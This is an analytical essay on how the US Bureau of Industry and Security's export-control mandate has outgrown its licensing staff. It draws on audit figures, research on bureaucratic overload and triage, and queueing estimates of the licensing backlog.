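# When a technology regulator's mandate grows faster than its staff, and what that predicts for AI oversight

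## What a technology regulator does and how its workload is measured

A technology regulator is a public body that decides who may make, sell or export a technology, and on what terms. Its mandate is the set of tasks that a law, order or minister gives it. A separate process, usually the annual budget, determines how many people it can hire, so staffing often lags behind the mandate. A new law can add duties on the day it takes effect, while the staff to carry them out may arrive years later or not at all. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced computer chips among many other things, is a well-documented case. The small public bodies that test or oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face the same problem.

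Most technology regulators do three jobs. They decide whether to approve applications, as when an aviation authority certifies an aircraft. They look for violations and punish them. They also collect information from companies, which nearly always know more about their products than the regulator does.

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, does all three for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced semiconductors and radars. The same chip can run a commercial AI service or a military one. The bureau also covers certain firearms and commercial satellite parts. Most ordinary commercial goods need no licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted, so the applications BIS receives concern more sensitive trade.

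### One licence application, step by step

Suppose a US company applies for a licence to ship a batch of advanced processors to a data-centre operator abroad. *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations that governs applications, gives BIS nine days for a first review, starting when the bureau registers the application in its electronic licensing system. Officials check that the company has classified the processors correctly and attached the required documents. If the shipment needs no licence, BIS returns the application and says so. Otherwise it approves the application, tells the company that it intends to refuse, or refers the case to other departments.

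The usual reviewers are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list of concerns that includes crime control and sanctions. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite the legal basis. One that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection.

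If the departments disagree, the case goes through a series of committees. The first is the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce appointee, decides after hearing the other departments. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal, but the appeal must be signed by a senior official confirmed by the Senate. An appeal from the next committee must be signed by the head of the department. The time limits for each stage add up to 90 days, the period within which BIS must resolve an application or have it referred to the President.

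| Stage | Days allowed | Day reached |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board (the secretaries of the four departments) | 11 | 85 |
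| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The 90 days on this clock can take much longer in calendar time because the clock stops while the company answers questions, while US officials check the buyer abroad (provided they request and report the check promptly), and while a foreign government supplies assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. Some sales to countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism also need 30 days' notice to Congress.

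The 90-day limit is also weaker than it sounds, because it comes from a 1995 executive order and the regulation that applies it, not from a statute. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey of exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, nonetheless calls it a "statutory benchmark", one that BIS often misses by respondents' account. In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* and the licensing section that follows, Congress expressed only a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that procedures should be consistent with the order and that BIS should generally decide within 30 days. The one binding rule nearby bars BIS from charging a fee for an application, so a rise in applications brings in no revenue to pay for more reviewers.

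Under the regulation, Defense loses its say at that stage if it misses its 30-day deadline. An exporter whose application is still undecided after BIS's 90 days has to keep waiting, because no provision grants the licence automatically. This makes it easy for a short-staffed bureau to let licence applications pile up.

### Checking what happens after the decision

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is with the declared user and is being used for the declared purpose. BIS makes some of these checks before it issues a licence and others after the goods have shipped. It also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties chosen by an interagency committee. Exports to these parties need a special licence, which is usually refused. BIS special agents, who have law enforcement powers, investigate suspected violations and can seek criminal or administrative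 penalties.

Much of this depends on the third job, collecting information. BIS grants licences based on what the applicant has stated about the goods, the buyer and the use. A false or misleading statement voids the licence from the day of issue, but the rule has no effect until someone discovers the falsehood, which takes staff.

### Counting staff and counting work

Correct staff figures for the same agency can differ a good deal because they count different things. A funded position is a job the budget pays for, whether or not anyone holds it, and a filled position is one that someone holds. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time for a year, so two half-time employees make one FTE, and a full-time employee who joins halfway through the year adds half of one. During a hiring drive, an agency therefore has more funded positions than filled ones, and its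 FTEs for the year may be lower still.

BIS illustrates the first difference. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau had 585 funded positions at the end of fiscal year 2024, of which 52 were vacant, leaving 533 people in post. Some of those 533 did not work on export controls, because BIS also houses a newer office that guards US communications and technology supply chains against foreign adversaries, so the staffing figure also depends on which positions are counted.

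Workload per position is the units of work in a year (applications, checks, cases) divided by the funded positions that handle them. It needs only two published numbers, which is its great advantage. The capacity gap is harder to obtain. It is the difference between the staff time a mandate requires and the staff time available, and in FTEs it comes to

$$\text{capacity gap} = \frac{\sum_i n_i t_i}{H} - F$$

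where *n* is the number of tasks of each type that the mandate calls for in a year, *t* the hours one such task takes, *H* the hours in a full-time working year and *F* the FTEs available.

An imaginary licensing office has 60 funded positions, but ten are vacant all year, which leaves 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs). It receives 12,000 applications that take six hours each and should make 500 end-use checks that take 40 hours each, for a total of 92,000 hours of work. At 1,600 working hours a year per FTE, the office needs 57.5 FTEs, so its capacity gap is 7.5. It could hide the whole gap by skipping 300 of the checks. If the goods became more complicated and each application took eight hours, the gap would triple to 22.5 FTEs, but the number of applications per funded position would still be 200.

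GAO raised a similar objection to BIS's own figures. The bureau gave the auditors counts of licence applications processed, Entity List additions, end-use checks and similar outputs, but none of these showed how long the work took or how many people it needed. Most of them also count finished work, so an agency that stopped making half its checks for lack of inspectors would report a lighter workload. BIS has not measured the frequency and duration of its activities across the whole bureau since 2016, and it stopped mentioning the plan based on that measurement in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. A March 2024 document proposed staffing numbers, but the material BIS gave the auditors did not include the model behind them. Anyone outside the bureau therefore has to rely mainly on workload per position, which shows the direction of change fairly well but is a poor guide to how many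 more staff the bureau needs.

### Why mandates outgrow administrations

Political scientists have found the same mismatch across whole governments. Much of this research comes from Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín and their colleagues, who start from an imbalance in politicians' incentives. Politicians get credit at once for proposing a new rule. They get much less for funding the officials who will apply it, because voters can rarely trace a well-run inspection service to a particular politician, and the agency often gets the blame for a badly run one.

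In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2023) compared the burden of implementing environmental and social policy with the capacity to do so in 21 wealthy democracies from 1976 to 2018. They measured burden with a grid of policy targets and instruments. The environmental grid has 50 targets, such as sulphur dioxide in the air, and 13 types of instrument, such as permits, bans and taxes. The size of a country's policy portfolio is the share of cells that its laws fill. Portugal's environmental portfolio grew from 2% of the grid in 1976 to 33% in 2018. They measured capacity with a single score that combines indicators such as merit-based hiring, tax collection and statistical competence with a measure specific to each sector. They then put burden and capacity on a common scale and took the ratio,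 with zero meaning that the two are in line by the standard of the whole sample.

Italy had the largest average gap in both environmental policy (1.97) and social policy (2.30). Norway had the smallest in environmental policy (−1.65) and Denmark the smallest in social policy (−1.86). At a gap of around 1, additional policy measures were largely ineffective. *Bureaucratic overburdening in advanced democracies* (2023), which Steinebach co-wrote, extends the period to 2020 and describes a "tipping point" past which further policies do more harm than good. Countries differ in how close they are to that point, but overburdening is the general trend.

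The 2023 comparison also found smaller gaps where the officials who write policy are responsible for carrying it out, and where those who carry it out have a voice in the drafting. The expected gap in social policy fell from 1.6 at the lowest degree of such integration to 0.10 at the highest. In environmental policy it fell from 0.10 to −0.40. BIS does not fit this argument well. It both writes and applies export regulations, which should keep its tasks and staff in step, but Congress and the White House assign it new tasks, Congress sets its funding, and BIS officials told GAO that statutory budget limits often made them reduce their staffing requests.

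These scores need careful handling because one cell in the grid may represent a single annual report or ten thousand inspections, and the capacity score measures a country's administration, not the headcount of any one agency. Neither field is technology regulation. The mechanism carries over best, and studies of individual agencies are more useful for understanding it.

Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in the *Conclusion* to their book *Triage Bureaucracy*, report that between 1976 and 2020 the average environmental portfolio in six European countries grew by 662% and the social one by 28.3%, while administrative resources in both fields stagnated at best. No general breakdown of government followed. They attribute this to triage, in which agencies without enough staff for all their duties choose which to delay, scale back or drop. In an earlier chapter, *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational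 Policy Triage* (2025), they grade triage by frequency (how routinely an agency makes such choices) and intensity (whether it slows a task or abandons it). An agency may protect the work that does the most good, clear the easy cases first, or attend to whatever is politically prominent.

Knill and colleagues expect an overloaded agency to triage less when ministers cannot easily shift the blame for failure, when the agency can lobby for more resources, and when its staff are committed enough to absorb extra work. Danish environmental administrations fit this pattern. In the book's *Appendix A Overview of the Empirical Evidence*, four central bodies score high on all three conditions and low on triage, while the municipal administrations score lower on every condition and show a medium level of triage.

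Case studies of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of new duties from everything else that happens to an agency. *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) comes closer by using a natural experiment in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Acid Rain Program, a scheme to cut power-plant emissions, in two phases. From 1995 the scheme covered plants in only six of the agency's ten regions, and from 2000 it covered nearly all fossil-fuel plants nationwide. Staff numbers in the six regions did not rise relative to the others. The study followed 4,338 industrial sites from 1990 to 2001 and left out inspections that concerned only the new programme, so any change it found would be in the agency's older duties.

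Before 1995, inspections in the two groups of regions moved roughly in parallel. By the third year of the programme, the probability that the EPA inspected a site in the six regions had fallen by about 22.6% relative to the other regions. State and local inspectors did not make up for the drop. Site visits fell most, while desk reviews of data that companies sent in rose slightly, but not enough to compensate. The difference between the regions disappeared around the time the programme reached all of them, as expected if the extra work caused it. A hidden factor could still explain the result, but its effect would have to be at least as large as the biggest departure from parallel trends before 1995.

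It is less certain how far this applies beyond the EPA. The published version, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, where triage was also a common response to overload. The interviews can show that triage happens in other countries, but not how much of it there is. Kaplaner and colleagues also point out that American administrators tend to have more freedom to move resources between tasks than those in countries with a stricter legal tradition, which makes triage more likely in the United States, where BIS operates.

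## How far the mandate of BIS has outgrown its staff

A common claim about BIS is that its tasks have multiplied while its staff has stood still. That is true of the unit that reviews licence applications and writes the export rules. It is not true of the bureau as a whole, which had 45% more funded positions in fiscal year 2024 than in 2013. (US fiscal years end on 30 September, so fiscal 2024 ended in September 2024.)

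### Where the new positions went

GAO found that BIS's annual appropriation from Congress grew by about $97 million between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, a rise of 104%, or 52% after inflation. Starting from 2013 makes the growth look a little larger than it was, because Congress took back $8.2 million of the bureau's money that year. Without that cut, the rise before inflation would have been about 87%. The budget grew by only about $39 million from 2013 to 2021, then by another $58 million in 2022 and 2023, including $22 million of temporary funding after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

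Funded positions rose from 403 to 585 over the same period, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, the supply-chain office that BIS added in fiscal 2022. That office does no export licensing.

| Unit of BIS | Positions, 2013 | Positions, 2024 | Change | Vacant at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (licensing and rule-writing) | 217 | 218 | +1 | 14 |
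| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +76 | 19 |
| Supply-chain office | 0 | 104 | +104 | 18 |
| Other management | 15 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | +182 | 52 |

The two units that run export controls together gained 77 positions, a rise of 20%, and 76 of those went to Export Enforcement.

The licensing side did get some help that the table does not show. Congress barred BIS from using the Ukraine money to create permanent positions, so the bureau hired 57 temporary staff. During fiscal 2023 and 2024 it moved 56 of them into vacant permanent jobs already in the budget, 30 in Export Administration and 26 in Export Enforcement. The number of funded licensing positions did not change, but fewer were vacant.

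Empty positions add considerably to the gap between BIS's mandate and its staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* gives the full-time equivalents (FTEs) that the bureau used in fiscal 2023. Export Administration had 218 positions and used 191 FTEs, and Export Enforcement had 247 positions and used 203. The whole bureau had 585 positions and used 415 FTEs, with much of the shortfall in the supply-chain office, which was still hiring.

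### How much work each position carries

BIS gave GAO counts of several kinds of work for 2013 and 2023. The 2025 budget request lists the number of positions in 2023, so the ratios below compare work and positions from the same year. Each of the two export-control units had the same number of positions in 2024 as in 2023. I divided the counts in the first five rows by the positions in Export Administration and those in the last two by the positions in Export Enforcement.

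| Work in the year | 2013 | 2023 | Change | Per position, 2013 | Per position, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% | 114 | 174 |
| Rulings on whether a transaction needed a licence | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% | 10 | 16 |
| Requests to classify a product | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% | 26 | 17 |
| Reviews of which department controls a product | 1,203 | 191 | −84% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
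| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Preventive actions and cases with charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% | 8.2 | 7.5 |

Licence applications per position in Export Administration rose by about half between 2013 and 2023. To keep the 2013 ratio, it would have needed about 332 positions in 2023 instead of 218. It actually had 191 full-time equivalents, or about 199 applications for each.

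These ratios cover everyone in Export Administration, including people who draft regulations, study the defence industry or inspect for treaty compliance, so an official who only reviews applications handles more than 174 a year. The rise may also be smaller than the applications alone suggest, because other requests fell. If applications, licence rulings, classification requests and jurisdiction reviews each count as one unit, the load per position rose by a third, from 156 to 208. This equal weighting is crude, since a classification request for a new chip design may take longer than a routine application, but even by this measure the load grew far faster than the staff.

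The large rise in Entity List additions is weaker evidence, because officials decide how many companies to list and can change the number with policy, whereas exporters decide how many applications BIS receives. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had listed no one since 9 October 2025, after adding 463 parties in 2022 and 465 in 2023. She cited press reports that the bureau had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, the drop reflects its leaders' choice at least as much as a lack of staff.

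The number of end-use checks per enforcement position is similarly hard to interpret. It was about six in both 2013 and 2023, which could mean that staff kept up with the need for checks. It could equally mean that each person can make only so many checks, whatever the need. Checks per licence application are more informative. BIS made 4.2 for every 100 applications in 2013 and 4.0 in 2023, so coverage of licensed exports hardly changed. Neither ratio covers goods smuggled without a licence application.

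BIS's work has therefore outgrown its staff in licensing and rule-writing, where positions were flat and the main workload grew by half. In enforcement, positions rose by 44%, about as fast as the work that BIS counts. Enforcement may still have been understaffed in both 2013 and 2023, as BIS argues by pointing to its agents' caseloads, but comparing growth rates cannot show whether it was.

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in fiscal 2025, according to Warren's letter. With 218 positions, that is 140 each, down from 174 in 2023. The drop may reflect slower processing rather than a lighter workload, because the count covers only finished applications. The average processing time rose from 38 days to 62 over the same two years.

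### Tasks added since the count began

Some of the growth in BIS's mandate came from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the bureau to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies that matter to national security, in consultation with other departments, industry and foreign governments. It also widened the bureau's authority over services that Americans perform abroad, such as consulting for a foreign military, even when no goods cross a border. By the time of GAO's audit, BIS had sent Congress ten reports on the technology provisions alone.

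Other duties came from the executive branch. In March 2020 the State Department transferred control of certain firearm and ammunition exports to the bureau. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to sweeping new restrictions on trade with Russia. In October 2022 the bureau also began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, to slow the development of AI for military use. These chip controls take more work than an ordinary product ban because officials must keep revising the technical thresholds and watch for shipments through third countries. A November 2026 rule extends the controls beyond physical shipments to customers who use the chips remotely.

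Tariffs have added a very different kind of work. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security after the Commerce Department has investigated them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists eight investigations under way in fiscal 2025, into cars, copper, critical minerals, heavy trucks, timber, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and commercial aircraft. BIS later opened others into goods including drones, wind turbines, polysilicon, medical equipment and robotics. It must also run a process for extending the steel and aluminium tariffs to more products made from those metals, and apply the results of each investigation once the president acts on it.

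Export Administration, the only unit whose positions had not grown, conducts the investigations. In its 2026 request, BIS asked for 19 more positions there, all for technical specialists to support enforcement. It asked for 40 positions and $20 million to staff the tariff programme a year later, after Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had launched more than a dozen investigations.

BIS's supply-chain office administers the connected-vehicle rule, which the bureau issued in January 2025. The rule bars certain Chinese and Russian software from US passenger cars starting in model year 2027 and certain hardware starting in model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers file declarations of conformity through a portal the office opened in March 2025. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said he expected this work to become routine and the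 office's total workload to stay steady, so he asked for no increase. He also said the bureau would consider similar rules for other sectors, which would need people to write and enforce them.

BIS sometimes loses a task before it gets the staff to do it. An executive order of October 2023 gave it new duties on AI, including collecting reports from US cloud companies whenever a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. In its fiscal 2025 budget request, BIS asked for $8.9 million and ten positions to do the work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress funded BIS at the previous year's level for all of fiscal 2025, so it did not get the positions.

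BIS's mandate can also shrink. The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden-era scheme for controlling chip exports worldwide. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies partly owned by listed ones. BIS also said in its 2026 budget request that it would cut unnecessary licence requirements and focus its reviewers on the riskiest transactions. Fewer requirements would reduce the licensing workload without new hiring, but only if the new rules are simple enough that exporters do not send in more questions instead.

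### What it means to have no workforce plan since 2016

The 2016 assessment, the last to measure the whole bureau's work, recommended growth for fiscal 2018 to 2022. When GAO asked whether anyone had used it after fiscal 2017, officials could not say, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

BIS decides its staffing request one year at a time. Officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from looking further ahead. They gave GAO no analysis of how they chose the number of positions in each request. A bureau that plans this way can tell Congress that it is busier than last year, but not how many positions would clear the licensing queue, or what the country would lose if the next 50 people went to enforcement instead of licensing.

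Unusually, BIS gave the reasoning behind its 2026 request. It asked for 193 more special agents, saying that its field agents averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Homeland Security Investigations. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators. If each had 23 cases, the total was about 3,450, and adding 193 agents would have reduced the average to about ten, the top of the target range. Reaching six would take 575 agents. The summary at the front of the same request puts the current average at 26 cases, which would leave each of the 343 agents with more than 11.

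The bureau also asked for 19 more technical specialists, who advise investigators on what a product is and whether it needed a licence. It described this as the minimum for keeping a similar ratio of specialists to investigators. At the time it had 33 specialists for 150 investigators, or one for every 4.5. With both increases it would have had 52 for 343, or one for every 6.6. Keeping the ratio would have taken about 42 new specialists rather than 19.

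I would not make too much of these slips, since a ratio borrowed from the FBI is better than no reasoning. But neither calculation uses the time a case takes, and a case about a network of front companies takes more work than one about a single mislabelled shipment. BIS offered no ratio for licence review. It wrote that its workload was hard to estimate because exports, tariff investigations and reviews of foreign investment depend on factors outside its control. That is true, and it is a reason to plan for several levels of demand. Federal personnel guidance asks agencies to look only two or three years ahead.

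The supply-chain office did have a recent estimate. In August 2021 the consultancy Deloitte gave BIS an assessment of the office's structure, workload and staffing, and the office got its 104 positions in fiscal 2023. The estimate may not have been decisive, because Congress had already said it expected BIS to take on this work, but the licensing side had no comparable estimate. Commerce has accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan for the whole bureau.

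### Staff and money since 2024

It is not clear how many people have left BIS since 2024. Warren's letter cites a loss of roughly 20%, from a June 2026 GAO report on the federal workforce, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department. The department also includes the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service and is many times the size of BIS, so its average is a poor guide to losses at BIS. Warren asked BIS how many of its employees had left since 20 January 2025, how many positions it was abolishing and how many it had refilled, with answers due by 12 August 2026.

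If BIS had lost staff at the department's rate, its headcount would have fallen from 533 at the end of fiscal 2024 to about 426. That is close to the 415 FTEs of fiscal 2023 and would have undone most of the recent hiring. This is only an illustration. A bureau can also lose people while its budget pays for more positions, and that may well be happening at BIS, because Congress raised its budget for 2026.

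BIS had asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million and 585 positions in 2024. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to the same publication's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* describes as money for enforcing export controls. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, as the House committee announced in *Advancing American Strength* (2026), nearly four months into the fiscal year.

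The extra $44 million was a 23% increase, and much of it went to enforcement. Kessler testified that the enforcement unit has 299 positions in fiscal 2026. That is 52 more than in 2024, although the bureau had asked for 226 more.

For fiscal 2027 BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Some summaries by law firms treat the 1,077 as additional staff, including Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, but the number is the total. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists the additions, and even if none of the categories overlap they come to 465:

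- 290 export enforcement agents
- 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases
- 40 export control officers stationed abroad
- 40 people for Section 232 tariff work
- 38 engineers to rule on whether products need licences and to testify in criminal cases

Enforcement would more than double, from 299 positions to 669. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The licensing side would get the engineers and the tariff staff, but neither group would mainly review licence applications. Licence review, where the load per position grew by half, would therefore gain almost no staff even if Congress granted every position. *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, similarly describes the increase as almost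 entirely for enforcement.

Congress seems willing to provide most of the money. The House committee's bill would give BIS the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*). Committee members approved it 32 to 28 in May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee's draft of 12 November would give the bureau $414 million, 76% more than in 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). The two committees are $36 million apart, down from $92 million a year earlier.

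Neither bill is law. Congress has instead passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. Agencies under a stopgap generally spend at the previous year's rate, so BIS could be nearly halfway through the fiscal year before it can start hiring on the larger budget.

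Hiring will then take more time. In fiscal 2023, when the supply-chain office received its 104 positions, the management unit it belongs to had 120 positions but used only 21 FTEs.

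## Why licensing backlogs form

A backlog consists of the applications an office has received but not yet decided. Every licensing office has one because review takes time. In fiscal 2023, BIS's licensing workload was up by half and its licensing staff was flat, but it still decided the average application in 38 days. In 2025 it processed fewer applications and took 62 days on average. A shortage of reviewers can cause such a slowdown, as can leaders who hold back certain applications, and readers can't tell these causes apart from a published average.

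### How waiting time rises with load

Suppose an officer reviews applications one at a time and spends half a working day on each, on average. Applications arrive irregularly, and some take far longer than others. The officer's load is the share of working time that the incoming applications need. If they need four days out of every five, the load is 80%. The simplest textbook model of a queue gives the average wait before the officer starts on an application:

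$$W = s \cdot \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where *s* is the average time one application takes and *ρ* is the load. The table applies the formula to this officer, and a related one to a team of ten who share a single queue.

| Load | Average wait, one officer (working days) | Average wait, team of ten (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 4.8 |

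An officer with a 99% load is about a quarter busier than one with an 80% load, but the applications wait 25 times as long because the officer has almost no spare time to catch up. An officer with one spare day a week can clear the backlog from a bad week fairly soon, while one with almost no spare time carries it for months. At a load of 100% or more, the average wait never stabilizes, and the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

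The fraction *ρ*/(1−*ρ*) also gives the time an office needs to recover from a stoppage. If all reviews stop for a month while applications keep arriving, an office with an 80% load needs four months to clear the extra applications, and an office with a 90% load needs nine.

The team of ten does much better, because an application waits only when all ten officers are busy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably works more like several small teams than one large one, since its officers specialise. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, one office handled the 12,328 applications for military items that had moved from the State Department's control list, a third of the year's total. An expert in military aircraft parts cannot easily take over a chip case, so the chip queue can be overloaded while officers in another specialty have time to spare.

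Small losses of staff time therefore lengthen waits sharply in a busy office. Applications to the single officer at an 85% load wait just under three days. If a tariff investigation takes up a tenth of the officer's hours, the load rises to 94% and the wait to eight and a half days. Closer scrutiny of each application has a similar effect.

An application also passes through several queues: the BIS officer, the reviewing departments, sometimes a committee, and whoever signs off at the end. The busiest queue largely determines how long the process takes, and hiring at the others only means that files reach it sooner.

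### How many applications are waiting

BIS's annual reports give the number of applications processed and the average processing time, but not the number still waiting. We can estimate that number with Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. Over a long period, the average number of pending cases equals the average number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each case stays in the system. The law holds regardless of the order in which officers take the cases.

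The 2023 figures cover the fiscal year, but the 2025 figures, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, cover the calendar year.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
| Processed per day | 104 | 84 |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days |
| Estimated number pending | about 3,950 | about 5,200 |

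The number of pending applications grew by almost a third, to an estimated 5,200, while the number of decisions fell by a fifth. If BIS had still been taking 38 days per application, about 3,200 would have been pending in 2025, so the slowdown accounts for roughly 2,000 of the 5,200.

The real number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that BIS processes as many applications as it receives. That may not have been true in 2025. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article on TTNews, draws on more than 20 people familiar with the bureau. Two of them said that the number of processed licences fell by about 25% in 2025, while another, who defended the bureau, said that applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, and if BIS kept up with arrivals in 2024, the backlog grew by around 4,000 applications during 2025. Senator Warren's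 July 2026 letter asked BIS for the numbers of applications received and processed, which would show whether the two matched.

The average also covers only finished cases, so it excludes applications that BIS holds indefinitely. Warren cited press reports that the bureau was holding routine applications this way. An office that clears its easy cases and leaves the difficult ones can report a falling average while its backlog gets older. BIS counts applications it returns without a decision as processed too. These made up 13% of the total in fiscal 2023, and the quick ones, such as those for shipments that turn out to need no licence, pull the average down.

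BIS defends its record by noting that its 62-day average is "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark" and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. But the limit applies to each application, and the average is a poor guide to how many exceed it. In a hypothetical case where four-fifths of applications took 20 days and the rest took 230, the average would be 62 days even though one in five was far over the limit. The true split could be much more favourable to BIS, especially as the official clock stops while an exporter answers questions. BIS could answer the criticism by publishing the share of applications it decides within 90 days on that clock.

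Even when licences moved quickly, exporters waited for other decisions from the same unit. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed licence applications in 38 days on average, but took an average of 201 days to answer requests to classify a product, which exporters use to find out which controls apply. It closed 3,700 of these requests that year, so by Little's law about 2,000 were pending at any time. The bureau seems to have prioritised licence decisions over this less visible duty.

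### What slowed the reviews

Most of the slowdown came before BIS lost staff in 2025. BIS reported that the average was already 60 days in calendar 2024, so 22 of the 24 extra days predate the departures. Headcount across BIS then fell by 101 people, or 19%, according to federal personnel figures in the Bloomberg article.

It is much less clear what happened in 2024. The number of applications had been stable for years. The Commerce Department's inspector general counted 189,814 decisions in fiscal 2018 to 2022 (Commerce OIG, 2024), or about 38,000 a year, almost exactly the 2023 figure. If the later fall of 25% is right, BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024, 7% more than in 2023. For officers already close to a full load, that increase alone could have lengthened waits sharply. Harder cases under the chip controls would also have lengthened them.

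Nobody outside the bureau can test either explanation, because the annual report for 2024 was still missing when Warren asked for it in July 2026. The 60-day figure rests on one sentence in the 2025 report, which the bureau's current leaders issued. They have an interest in showing that little changed under their leadership.

Disputes between departments add little to the average processing time, though they can cause long delays for the exporters involved. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023, 1.6% of the total, and 45 went on to the next committee. Even if each of the 614 had taken 100 days longer than an ordinary case, the overall average would have risen by less than two days. GAO found that some disputes were avoidable. Officials in the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended refusal just to trigger the dispute process, because it gave them information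 about the buyer that they could not easily find in BIS's several computer systems.

#### Applications for China

License applications for exports to China took longer than others well before 2025. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, told Congress that they took about 77 days in 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, the South China Morning Post reported. Applications for China made up 13% of the inspector general's five-year total. At those rates, they accounted for about a quarter of the total time applications spent waiting.

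Exporters now report that many applications to export to China stall at the last stage of review until the bureau's leaders decide on policy. If such holds added 130 days to 13% of applications, the average processing time would rise by 17 days, even if officers' workloads did not change. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten these waits.

#### Pauses and shutdowns

BIS paused many reviews around 5 February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and within days had an unusually high backlog (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*, 2025). The then-acting under secretary had asked to examine many of the applications himself. After he was replaced late that month, the bureau resumed some of the work (Export Compliance Daily, *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, 2025), but further stops and starts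 followed. By August, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn described the bureau as understaffed and licensing as almost "stagnant" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says*, 2025).

BIS reported only that the 43-day shutdown in the last quarter of the year slowed reviews at Commerce and the partner departments. Had reviews stopped altogether while applications kept arriving at 84 a day, about 3,600 would have piled up. According to *Patience tried by export license backlog*, an export consultant's commentary in FreightWaves, an earlier shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 forced BIS to put classification requests and encryption reviews on hold.

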